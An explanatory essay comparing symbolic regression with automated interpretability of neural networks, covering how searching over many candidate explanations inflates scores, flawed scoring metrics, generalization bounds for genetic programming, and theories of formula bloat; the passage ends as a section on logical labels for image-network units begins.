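# Spurious laws and overfitting in machine-generated explanations of neural networks

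## What do symbolic regression and automated interpretability have in common?

Symbolic regression is the automated search for a formula that fits a dataset. Ordinary regression starts from a form that a person has chosen, such as a straight line, and works out the slope and intercept, while symbolic regression searches for the form as well as the numbers. Automated interpretability uses programs, usually language models, to explain the internal parts of a neural network, for example by describing what makes a unit active or what it contributes to the output. Symbolic regression produces equations and automated interpretability produces mostly English sentences, but the procedure is much the same. A program proposes candidate explanations, scores each one, and keeps those that score best.

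Symbolic regression is much older than automated interpretability, which in its present form dates only from 2023. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) traces the method's roots to programs such as BACON, which Langley introduced in 1977 to find relationships between variables in data, and credits Koza's 1992 work with popularizing it. Physicists have used symbolic regression to recover known laws from observations, an ambition called "automating Kepler". Its researchers have three decades of experience with formulas that fit well but are wrong, and the two fields' methods are similar enough that this experience may be useful in automated interpretability.

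### Searching for a formula

Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, selects the better ones, and recombines and mutates them. The program stores each formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the leaves. The tree for x² + 1 has a plus sign at the top. One branch ends in the constant 1, and the other leads to a multiplication sign with two branches that each end in x. Trees are convenient because the program can replace any branch with another and still have a valid formula.

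Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, work through a very small run. The target is x² + x + 1, but the program is given only its values at 21 points between −1 and 1. It can build candidate formulas from x, random constants and the four arithmetic operations. The score, which genetic programming calls fitness, is the sum of the absolute errors at these points, so lower is better. The starting population is four random formulas: x + 1, with an error of 7.7; x² + 1, with 11.0; the constant 2, with 17.98; and x, with 28.7.

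The program then selects parents at random but favours those with good scores, so a poor formula still has some chance of being chosen. Here it copies x + 1 unchanged into the next generation. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new random one. In this case it changes the constant 2 to 1, which lowers the error from 17.98 to 11.0. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another. One crossover just produces x again. The other starts from x² + 1, written as x · x + 1, and replaces one x with the whole formula x + 1. The result, (x + 1) · x + 1, equals x² + x + 1, which has zero error, so the run stops.

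Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500 and say runs usually last between ten and fifty generations, so a single run may score 5,000 to 25,000 candidates, or more, on the same data.

The example also leaves out constant fitting. The candidate x² + x − 1 has the right structure, but it misses the target by 2 at each of the 21 points, for a total error of 42, so it ranks below all four of the random formulas above. Early genetic programming drew constants at random and relied on evolution to improve them, so it would probably have discarded this candidate. Many current programs first run a numerical optimiser that adjusts the constants within each formula. Aldeia explains that this has to happen before selection, so that each structure is scored with its best constants. Newer programs also replace or supplement mutation and crossover with neural networks, including language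 models, that propose formulas directly, but they still have to score the proposals and choose among them.

### Explaining a feature

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers called activations. Researchers have long tried to work out what its individual units, or neurons, respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes early work in which people inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. This was hard to do for a whole network because there are too many neurons, and many of them are active in several unrelated contexts.

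In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, and William Saunders devised the scoring method. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages of text and selected the 20 passages that most activated each neuron. GPT-4 received these passages with the neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word) and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 then received the explanation and some text, without the real activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation scored higher the closer these predictions were to the real activations.

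Later work kept this design and changed the thing it explains. In place of neurons, researchers now often use the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that one treats as a single thing to be explained. The hope is that each will have one meaning where a neuron has several. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for such features, and it shows what has become the standard sequence:

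1. Run the network on a large body of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some of the active passages (here 40, of 32 tokens each) and have it write a sentence that says what they share.
3. Give the sentence to another model, the scorer, which uses it to predict where the feature is active in further passages.
4. Keep the sentence if it scores well. Some systems have the explainer write several sentences and keep the best. Bills and colleagues also tried revision, in which GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and then rewrote the explanation in light of the neuron's activations on them.

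Three scores are in common use. An example from EleutherAI, a research group, can illustrate them. In it, a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer has written only "the word stop", which is too broad.

To compute the 2023 simulation score, a scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations over all tokens, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

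For the detection score, the scorer sees whole passages and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. For fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the scorer answers whether they fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measures both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive items and the share of negative items that the scorer gets right, so a scorer that answers yes to everything gets 0.5. With the explanation "the word stop", a scorer should recognise every passage in which the feature is active. If a quarter of the other passages contain phrases like "bus stop", it will wrongly answer yes for those, and its balanced accuracy in detection will be (1 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.875.

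### Circuits, interventions and agents

All three scores concern when a feature is active, not what the network does with it. To study that, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components said to carry out a given task, and test them by interfering with the network as it runs.

Ablation, the simpler kind of intervention, replaces a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over a dataset, to see what stops working. Activation patching replaces them with activations saved from a run on a different input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model first runs on "The Louvre is in", and its activations are saved. It then runs on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the answer moves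 towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Because the two prompts are otherwise alike, patching components that handle only English grammar should have no effect, whereas ablating them might.

Patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean one shows which are necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the clean prompt into the corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore it. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, corrupting either one will break it, but restoring only one will not bring it back, so a researcher who ran only the second experiment would miss both components.

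Researchers can also score an explanation by intervening on the network. Bills and colleagues proposed replacing a neuron's real activations with the ones the scorer predicted and measuring how far the network's output shifts. A score of 1 means the output did not shift, and 0 means the predictions did no better than the neuron's average activation. This score takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation instead.

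In the pipelines described so far, a person decides which experiments to run, whereas agents choose their own. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA, an agent for vision models. When asked about a neuron that responded to people in formal dress, MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations and tested each one by generating and editing images. Adding a bow tie to a face raised the neuron's activity. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent for the components of circuits in language models. In each round, it reviews the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, such as patching, until it reaches a final description.

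### The parallel, and three ways to be wrong

| | Symbolic regression | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What is explained | How one measured quantity depends on others | When a feature is active, or what a component of a circuit does |
| Space of candidates | Formulas made from a chosen set of operators, variables and constants | English sentences; for circuits, also subsets of components |
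| Proposer | Mutation and crossover, or a neural network | A language model, as explainer or agent |
| Score | Prediction error, often together with the size of the formula | Simulation, detection or fuzzing score |
| Selector | Selection in every generation, then the choice of a final formula | A rule that keeps the best-scoring sentence, or the agent's own decision to stop |
| Final check | Held-out data, or a known law | Held-out text, an intervention, or an expert's explanation |

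Held-out data are examples that were not used to propose or select an explanation. They guard against overfitting, in which an explanation matches accidental details of the examples used to select it and does worse on new ones. The term "spurious law" is broader. It covers any formula or explanation that fits the examples used to choose it but does not describe the process that produced them, including some that predict new examples very well. Spurious laws can arise in three ways, which call for different remedies.

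One is a chance fit, such as a formula that fits noise in the measurements. Similarly, an explainer might label a feature "legal text" because most of the twenty passages it received happened to come from court judgments, when the feature is really active on dates. Chance fits become more likely as a search scores more candidates on the same examples. MIT CSAIL reports that the agent MAIA also sometimes draws a conclusion too early, from very little evidence. New examples usually expose a chance fit, because the same coincidence seldom recurs.

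When a score measures the wrong thing, testing on fresh examples doesn't help, and a better score is needed. Suppose a search ranks formulas by their correlation with the data. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so 2x² + 2x + 5 gets a perfect score against the target x² + x + 1, although it is wrong at every point, and it will get a perfect score on any new data from the same source. The simulation score is also a correlation, and EleutherAI points out a related weakness, which is that a scorer can still do well if it predicts activity on every "stop", whatever comes before it.

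Finally, several answers may fit the data equally well. Because x³ equals x at x = −1, 0 and 1, a dataset with only those three points cannot distinguish x² + x + 1 from x³ + x² + 1, even with no noise and a sensible score. A measurement at x = 2 would distinguish them, since the first formula gives 7 there and the second gives 13. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter post on the 2023 work, gives a similar example from inside a network. A neuron that is active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. A record of when the neuron is active fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires another kind of evidence, such as an intervention on the neuron.

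### Where the parallel breaks down

A formula has an exact meaning. Anyone who puts x = 1 into x² + x + 1 gets 3, so any prediction error is due to the formula alone. An explanation in English has to be interpreted before it can be scored, and two scorers may disagree about whether "words about returning" covers "retreat" or "regression". The score then depends on the scorer as well as the explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) addresses this by treating each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that refer to a certain concept. The paper also raises the possibility of replacing English with something that has a fixed interpretation, such as a programming language, which would make automated interpretability much more like symbolic regression.

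A neural network feature may also have no short description in English. In genetic programming, a set of ingredients is called sufficient if some combination of them expresses the solution. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are not sufficient for the exponential function, so a search limited to them can only approximate it. OpenAI acknowledges that neurons may behave in ways too complex to describe briefly, or represent concepts that people have no words for. Nobody knows in advance whether English is sufficient to describe a given feature.

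Automated interpretability, however, has far better access to evidence than symbolic regression often does. Someone looking for a law of planetary motion must rely on astronomers' observations, which are often few, and cannot experiment on the planets to get more. A researcher can run a network on any input, as often as needed, and can change a single activation while holding everything else fixed. Experiments on a network can therefore address many ambiguities that a symbolic regression program must leave unresolved. The standard pipeline makes little use of this, because it only records when features are active. OpenAI said in 2023 that even a high-scoring explanation from its own method describes a correlation, and could do very poorly on text unlike the text that produced it.

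## Why does a longer search turn up more false explanations?

Any score computed from a limited number of examples depends partly on luck. When a program scores many candidate explanations on the same examples and keeps the best, it tends to keep one that was lucky, so the winner's score overstates its quality. This overstatement is called search-induced overfitting. It grows with the number of candidates, even if all of them are worthless.

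### Picking the best of many worthless explanations

If an explanation has nothing to do with the feature it is meant to describe, the true correlation between predicted and real activations is 0. The correlation measured on n independent examples still varies around 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 examples. A single such explanation is as likely to score −0.1 as 0.1.

Now suppose a program scores M such explanations, all independent of each other. The chance that all of them score below a given value is the chance that one does, raised to the power M. This chance shrinks quickly as M grows, so the expected highest score rises. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected highest score is 1.54 standard deviations above the average for 10 explanations, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is about 0.15, 0.25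 or 0.32. The highest-scoring explanation is no better than the others, so its expected score on fresh examples is 0 in each case.

A false explanation that gets the top score by chance may also displace a real one. The last column below covers a case where the candidates include one real but weak explanation, with a true correlation of 0.2.

| Worthless candidates | Average score of the best one | Chance that at least one exceeds 0.2 | Chance that the real explanation outscores them all |
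|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 21% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 90% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | almost 100% | 11% |

A longer search can also find good explanations that a shorter one would have missed. Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on how often the extra candidates are good.

The bias grows slowly as the search gets longer and falls faster as examples are added. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds only 0.07, while four times as many examples would halve every figure in the second column. Averaging over features does not remove the bias. If a pipeline keeps the best-scoring of ten worthless explanations for each of 5,000 features, the winners' average score will be very close to 0.15, because the pipeline selected each one for a score that was high by chance.

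### Why 1,600 tokens may count as about 100 examples

Interpretability pipelines score explanations on samples of far more than 100 tokens. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of a certain type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They scored each description on 25 excerpts, 20 that most activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Each excerpt has up to 65 tokens after a fixed opening, and they pooled all the tokens, about 1,600, into a single correlation. If the tokens were independent, the correlation would have a standard deviation of only 0.025.

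But tokens from one text share a topic, a language and a format. If an excerpt comes from a contract, an explanation such as "formal language" will be right or wrong about many of its tokens at once. The standard correction for such clusters in survey statistics divides the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between members of a cluster. If ρ were 0.2, for illustration, 1,625 tokens would count as 1,625 / (1 + 64 × 0.2), or about 118 independent examples. The standard deviation would be back near 0.1.

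Most features are also active on very few tokens, so high scores occur by chance more often than a bell curve implies. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 1,600 independent tokens, and a worthless explanation predicts activity on 10 tokens chosen at random. If two of the predicted tokens match, the correlation is about 0.2, almost eight standard deviations above 0. Under a bell curve, a score that high would practically never occur, but here it occurs about once in 650 tries.

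### Oversearching

Machine-learning researchers met this problem in the 1990s, in programs that learn rules of the form "if A, then B" from examples. In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found that searching more extensively for rules lowered predictive accuracy on many of the real-world problems they investigated. According to *GPU-Accelerated Parameter Optimization for Classification Rule Learning* (Harris, Panangadan and Prasanna, 2016), Quinlan and Cameron-Jones speculated that any training dataset contains "fluke theories", which fit it well but predict poorly, and that a more extensive search is more likely to find them.

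Many of these programs use beam search, which builds rules one condition at a time and keeps the best b rules of each length. With b = 1, the program follows a single path. With no limit on b, the search is exhaustive, so it finds every good rule and every fluke. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed layered search as a remedy. It starts with a narrow beam, widens it step by step, and stops when two widenings in a row fail to produce a better rule. Layered search often gave more accurate results than the narrowest search or a moderately wide one.

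How much harm a wide search does also depends on the score. Harris and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic datasets, using cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on one part of the data and testing on the rest) to choose the beam size and a second setting that makes the score favour rules covering many examples. When they tuned only the beam size, the result beat a standard configuration on 419 datasets and lost on 403, little better than chance. When they tuned both settings, it won on 511 and lost on 416, and cross-validation chose wide beams more often. A wider search apparently does less harm when the score requires more evidence for each candidate.

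Oversearching is one case of what statisticians call multiple comparisons. Whenever a learning program compares several items by score and keeps the highest, the winning score is biased upward. The program's mistake is to judge the winner as if it had been the only candidate, and this can happen at every level of a search. For example, when a program that builds a decision tree picks a variable to split the data on, a variable with 50 possible cut-off points gets 50 chances to score well, while a yes-or-no variable gets one, so the program tends to pick variables with many values. When it considers extending the tree, it compares the best of many possible branches with no branch at all, and so it adds branches that fit noise. When it makes the same mistake in choosing among whole trees, it oversearches.

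Symbolic regression involves comparisons at all these levels, and it can overfit severely on small datasets. *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* (de França, 2025) reports that one program sometimes achieved a perfect R² of 1 while its settings were being tuned on training data, then a negative R² on test data. A negative R² means that the formula predicts worse than always guessing the average. De França also describes an earlier study of genetic programming in which larger populations could make results worse, while limiting tree depth reduced overfitting.

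### A bound for symbolic regression

Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, proved a limit on how far a formula's error on new data can exceed its error on the data used to find it. Their theorem covers all expression trees with at most s nodes and a depth of at most D, where depth is the number of steps from the top of the tree to the furthest leaf. Given m independent examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every such formula f:

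L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + C₁RG√(s/m) + C₂B√(ln|T|/m) + C₃√(ln(1/δ)/m)

L(f) is the expected error on new data from the same source, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L̂(f) is the average error on the m examples. |T| is the number of allowed tree structures, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants not specified in the theorem. The inequality holds for all the allowed formulas at once, so it also holds for whichever one a search selects.

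The structure-selection term, C₂B√(ln|T|/m), accounts for choosing among structures, where B limits the size of any formula's output. It comes from much the same calculation as the expected best score among M worthless explanations. If their chance scores have standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is at most σ√(2 ln M). For 1,000 candidates and σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.37, not far above the actual expected maximum of 0.32. In the theorem, B/√m corresponds to σ and |T| corresponds to M.

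The constant-fitting term, C₁RG√(s/m), accounts for the overfitting that can come from adjusting the constants within a structure. R limits the size of the constants, and G limits how strongly the output reacts to a change in them. Nomura and colleagues give exp(exp(c₁x)) as an example of a sensitive formula and sin(c₂x) + c₃x as a more stable one. At x = 1, raising c₁ from 1 to 1.1 increases exp(exp(c₁x)) from 15.2 to 20.2. The same change to both c₂ and c₃ adds only 0.15 to sin(c₂x) + c₃x. Sensitive formulas are more prone to overfitting because small changes to their constants can make them fit noise.

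The number of possible structures grows very fast with tree depth. With seven operators (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine and the exponential) and four leaf symbols (x, y, the number 1 and an adjustable constant), there are 4 trees of depth 0, each a single leaf. There are 80 trees of depth 1 or less, made up of the 4 leaves, 3 × 4 = 12 trees that apply sine, cosine or the exponential to a leaf, and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 trees that join two leaves with an arithmetic operator. In general, if there are N trees up to one depth, there are 4 + 3N + 4N² up to the next. This gives 25,844 trees up to depth 2, about 2.7 billion up to depth 3 and 3 × 10¹⁹ up to depth 4. Since the bound depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of trees, going from depth 3 to depth 4 raises the structure-selection term by only 44%.

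Nomura and colleagues use a general formula instead of counting the trees directly. In this example, each extra node multiplies the formula's count by ρ × 7 × 4, where ρ = 4cos²(π/(D + 2)) reflects the number of possible shapes and D is the depth limit. A depth limit of 3 gives ρ = 2.618, a limit of 10 gives 3.73, and ρ approaches 4 as the limit rises. For trees of up to 15 nodes and depth 3, the formula gives about 10²⁸, leaving out smaller factors, while the true number is 2.7 billion. The formula overcounts because it allows a node to have any number of branches, although no operator here takes more than two inputs, and it allows 28 labels for every node, although an operator has only 7 options and a leaf only 4. This raises the structure-selection term by a factor of only about 1.7, because the term depends on the square root of the logarithm of the count.

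Limiting the size or depth of candidates lowers the bound, and so does parsimony pressure, which is any rule that makes a search favour smaller candidates. These measures may reduce actual overfitting by a different amount, or not at all, because an upper bound only limits how large the gap can be. With B = 1, C₂ = √2 and 100 examples, the structure-selection term for the depth-3 trees is 0.66 on an error scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. With 10,000 examples, the term falls to 0.07. Nomura and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis considers the worst case, ignores the particular dataset, and may be conservative.

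The bound also cannot show that a longer search does more harm, because it does not depend on the search's length. Runs that score 5,000 trees and five million trees from the same set T have the same guarantee. Nomura and colleagues suggest that a bound based on the structures a search effectively explores could be much tighter. However, replacing |T| with the number of trees scored would not be valid, because genetic programming builds later candidates from earlier ones that scored well, so different data would have led it to different trees.

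### How many tries does an interpretability pipeline make?

An interpretability pipeline usually has many features to explain. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an agent for explaining features, gives the example of a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 of them. If all 16,000 explanations were worthless and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, about 360 would exceed 0.2, and the best would score about 0.4. The number of features therefore matters if a researcher presents the highest scorers as the concepts that the network represents most clearly, although it does not bias any individual score.

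A pipeline may also try several explanations for each feature. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions of what made its activation strongly positive and 25 of what made it strongly negative, and kept the best of each 25. They generated about 23 million descriptions for the whole model. The best of 25 independent worthless descriptions would score about 0.2, but some of the descriptions they kept score much higher. For one neuron, five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best description was a list of word fragments such as "ab" and "stab", and its score is too high to be plausibly explained by luck in five tries.

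Choi and colleagues also found that the best score rises with the number of descriptions, following a power law. Luck alone would also raise the best score on the texts used to pick the best description, so measuring how much of such a rise is real requires scoring on other texts. Their split of the texts into training, validation and test sets makes this check possible.

Developers add another layer of selection when they revise the explainer's prompt. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the score for each feature has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winning prompt's average will be about 0.04 too high by luck when it covers 20 features, but only 0.004 too high when it covers 2,000.

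Results from refinement loops, in which a model revises its explanation after receiving a score, are harder to interpret. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports average scores over five rounds of revision for small samples of neurons, five from each of four layers. The scores rose steadily at first and then levelled off, and the paper concludes that five rounds are enough for stable explanation quality. But keeping the best of a growing number of worthless explanations produces a similar curve, so the curve's shape cannot show whether the explanations improved or the best score rose by chance. If the scores of worthless explanations average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected best score is 0 with one explanation and 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with two, three, four and five.

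In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent revise a one-shot explanation up to four times, and then rank the candidates on seven measures. If all five candidates were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time. A revision ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. The paper concludes that refinement consistently outperforms the one-shot explanation, but the Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would produce. With GPT-4o mini, the original explanation ranked first 34% of the time in one layer and 39% in another, well above the 20% expected by chance.

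Some of the seven measures also use very few examples. One asks a scorer to classify five active and five inactive passages. A scorer that guesses at random gets at least eight of ten right 5.5% of the time. With five independent candidates, the chance that at least one does this well is about 25%.

The revisions may still have helped. For one feature, the original explanation mentioned only technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions also mentioned informal French phrasing, and all ranked above the original. Scoring the original and final explanations on new text could show how common such cases are, which the win rates cannot.

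### Why model calls are a poor measure of tries

The number of calls to the explainer can greatly overstate the number of effective tries, so subtracting the score that luck would give in that many independent tries can correct too much. An explainer that receives the same passages 1,000 times may return mostly paraphrases, which all get nearly the same score. If the scores of any two worthless explanations have a correlation of 0.9, the expected best of 1,000 is 0.10, the same as for four independent explanations, whereas 1,000 independent ones would give 0.32. Choi and colleagues varied the passages and the worked example in the prompt to get more diverse descriptions. More diversity improves the chance of finding a good explanation, but it also brings the number of effective tries closer to the number of calls.

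The number of calls to the model can also greatly undercount the explanations considered. A model that reasons before answering may consider a dozen labels in one call and reject all but one, and the number of calls doesn't include the rejected labels. Even a single answer is selected from the many descriptions that would fit the passages in the prompt.

The problem gets worse when a search uses earlier scores to build new explanations. Suppose a program scores 100 worthless explanations on 100 independent examples, and about half get correlations slightly below 0. The program reverses the predictions of that half, then averages all 100 sets. The average will have a correlation of about 0.6 with the real activations on these examples, but an expected correlation of 0 on new ones. That 0.6 is far above the 0.32 expected from the best of 1,000 candidates, though the program has scored only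 101. Crossover can accumulate chance correlations in a similar way, and so can an agent that joins parts of its earlier explanations with "or". The effect should be weaker for agents, since an English explanation has room for only a few clauses, but this is an inference from the arithmetic rather than a measured result.

### Is this error easier to remove in interpretability?

Interpretability researchers arguably need to worry less about false explanations from long searches than researchers who use symbolic regression. A language model generates a few sensible explanations, whereas genetic programming tries thousands of formulas without regard to their meaning. New activations are also easy to collect, while data for symbolic regression are often scarce.

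Cutting the number of candidates reduces the bias only slowly. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 25,000 independent worthless candidates would score about 0.41 and the best of 25 about 0.20, so a thousandfold reduction only halves the bias. Proposing sensible candidates helps more, because a lucky candidate is less likely to score highest when the search includes good ones. But a sensible label can still be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an earlier method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

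If a researcher scores the winning explanation once on text that wasn't used in the search, luck in the search doesn't inflate that score, no matter how many candidates the explanation beat. This is seldom too expensive. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Held-out text has to stay out of the search. If an agent receives its score on that text and then revises its explanation, the text has become part of the search. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) recommends dividing data into three parts: one for scoring candidates during the run, one for selecting among the resulting models, and one for estimating the error of those selected.

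Fresh text is also of limited use if the feature is rarely active. A feature active on one token in a million will appear about ten times in 10 million tokens, the amount Paulo and colleagues used, and the explainer and scorer have to share those ten examples.

When fresh examples are plentiful, overfitting caused by search should be easier to remove than in symbolic regression. But more data will not distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions, or correct a score that measures the wrong thing. In stored fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 small, Chen found that each active passage was a 17-token window with the feature's strongest activation on the ninth token. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the explanation, gets almost every item right and would do just as well on a million more items of the same kind. A longer search can make this worse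 because each added candidate might score well only because of a flaw in the scoring, and such a candidate will keep its high score on fresh data.

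## Why do machine-found explanations grow longer than they need to be?

Genetic programming usually starts from small random formulas, and some growth is necessary because a very small formula may be unable to fit the data. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that formulas often kept growing without a matching gain in score, which is called bloat. Poli and colleagues describe the usual pattern of bloat, in which the average size of the formulas hardly changes for some generations and then rises quickly.

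The formula x² + x + 1 has seven nodes when written as x · x + x + 1. A bloated version might be

x · x + x + 1 + (x − x) · (x · x + 3)

This expression has 17 nodes but gives the same value as the shorter one for every x, because the added part is multiplied by x − x, which is 0.

In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) let some runs continue for up to a million generations. Their target, x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², can be written with only 15 nodes as (x · x · x − x) · (x · x · x − x), but crossover produced trees with almost 400 million. Some of the growth in their experiments came with better scores, since scores in runs with 4,000 formulas kept improving slightly for thousands of generations. In those runs, size grew roughly as the number of generations raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.9. With a power of 1.5, a run ten times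 as long produces formulas about 32 times as large.

### Four theories of bloat

One theory, which Langdon and Banzhaf trace to Andrew Singleton, is that inert material protects the working parts of a formula from crossover, which replaces a randomly chosen branch and usually damages a formula that already works. In the 17-node formula, five nodes belong to the branch x · x + 3, and replacing any part of that branch doesn't change the predictions. If crossover picks nodes at random, 29% of replacements are harmless. If the inert branch had 100 nodes, 89% would be. Inert material doesn't improve a formula's own score, but it lets more of the formula's offspring match that score.

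Removal bias is a related theory. Inert branches tend to be low in the tree, so they are smaller than average. In the 17-node formula, the branches that crossover can safely remove average 2.2 nodes, compared with 3.6 for all branches. If the other parent is a copy of the same formula, the inserted branch also averages 3.6 nodes. Offspring that lose an inert branch therefore keep their parent's predictions and gain 1.4 nodes on average.

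Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, proposed a more general cause: a given solution has many more long versions than short ones. In the 17-node formula, almost any of the 25,844 trees of depth 2 or less counted earlier could replace x · x + 3 without changing the predictions. Once a search stops finding improvements, most of the candidates it keeps only match the current score, and most of those are long. Langdon and Poli tested this on programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection by score and concluded that selection caused the growth.

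The crossover bias theory starts from the fact that crossover removes as much material as it inserts, on average, so it does not change the average size. It does change how sizes are distributed. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, studied populations that undergo crossover without selection. If every operator takes two inputs, the share of formulas with n operators approaches

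(1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × pⁿ

Here C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and p depends on the average size. They did not prove this formula, but it closely matched their simulations. In one simulation, every tree began with 31 nodes, and the average was about 27 after 500 generations. For that average, p is 0.397, and the formula predicts that 12.5% of trees have one node, 9.0% have three and 7.1% have five. Nearly 29% of the trees are therefore too small to express even x² + x + 1. Selection discards most of these small trees because they score badly, which raises the average size, and crossover then produces more small trees.

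### The size evolution equation

Poli and colleagues give an equation that any theory of bloat has to satisfy:

E[µ(t + 1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

The left side is the expected average size in the next generation. On the right, ℓ is a size, p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a formula of that size in generation t, and the sum covers all sizes.

Suppose half the formulas in a population have size 5 and a score of 4, and the other half have size 15 and a score of 6. The average size is 10. Selection in proportion to score picks small formulas 40% of the time and large ones 60% of the time, so the expected average size in the next generation is 5 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.6, or 11. If both sizes had the same score, the expected average would stay at 10.

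The equation assumes that crossover is symmetric, meaning that the chance of cutting the two parents at particular points doesn't depend on which parent the program draws first. Under this assumption, crossover doesn't change the expected average size, so any systematic growth must come from selection. Removal bias is consistent with this, because when two copies of the 17-node formula cross over, their offspring still average 17 nodes. The offspring that lost an inert branch average 18.4 nodes, and the rest, most of which are damaged, average 16.4, so the population grows only when selection discards the damaged ones.

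Langdon and Banzhaf's smallest populations, with 48 formulas, also fit the equation. Once the trees were huge, there were many generations in which every formula had the same score. Selection then couldn't favor one formula over another, so size could fall as well as rise. In most of these runs, the trees repeatedly grew very large and then collapsed.

A search that rewrites candidates in some other way may add more nodes than it removes. The right side of the equation then needs another term, the average change due to rewriting. If each rewrite added two nodes on average, the average size in the example would grow from 10 nodes to 13. Even if all the scores were equal, it would grow from 10 to 12.

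### Bloat is different from overfitting

Inert material makes a formula longer without changing its predictions, so the 17-node formula is exactly as accurate as the seven-node one on any data. An overfitted formula can be short. Suppose a quantity is always 5, but two noisy measurements give 4.9 at x = 1 and 5.2 at x = 2. The formula 4.6 + 0.3x has five nodes and fits both measurements exactly, but it predicts 7.6 at x = 10. Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, note that eliminating bloat does not necessarily eliminate overfitting, or vice versa, and propose a separate measure for each.

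Harmless and harmful additions to an explanation can be hard to tell apart when data are limited. If the only data are at x = −1, 0 and 1, the term x³ − x is zero at every point and appears inert, but adding it to a correct formula would make predictions wrong elsewhere. Similarly, an exception in an English explanation may appear harmless only because the test passages include no case it applies to.

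### Do explanations of networks grow in the same way?

The closest parallel to a bloated formula comes from image networks, where some methods label each unit with a logical formula. These methods use images with annotations such as "cat" or "white" on every pixel. A search combines these concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT to find the label whose pixels best match the areas where the unit is strongly active. The match is measured by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

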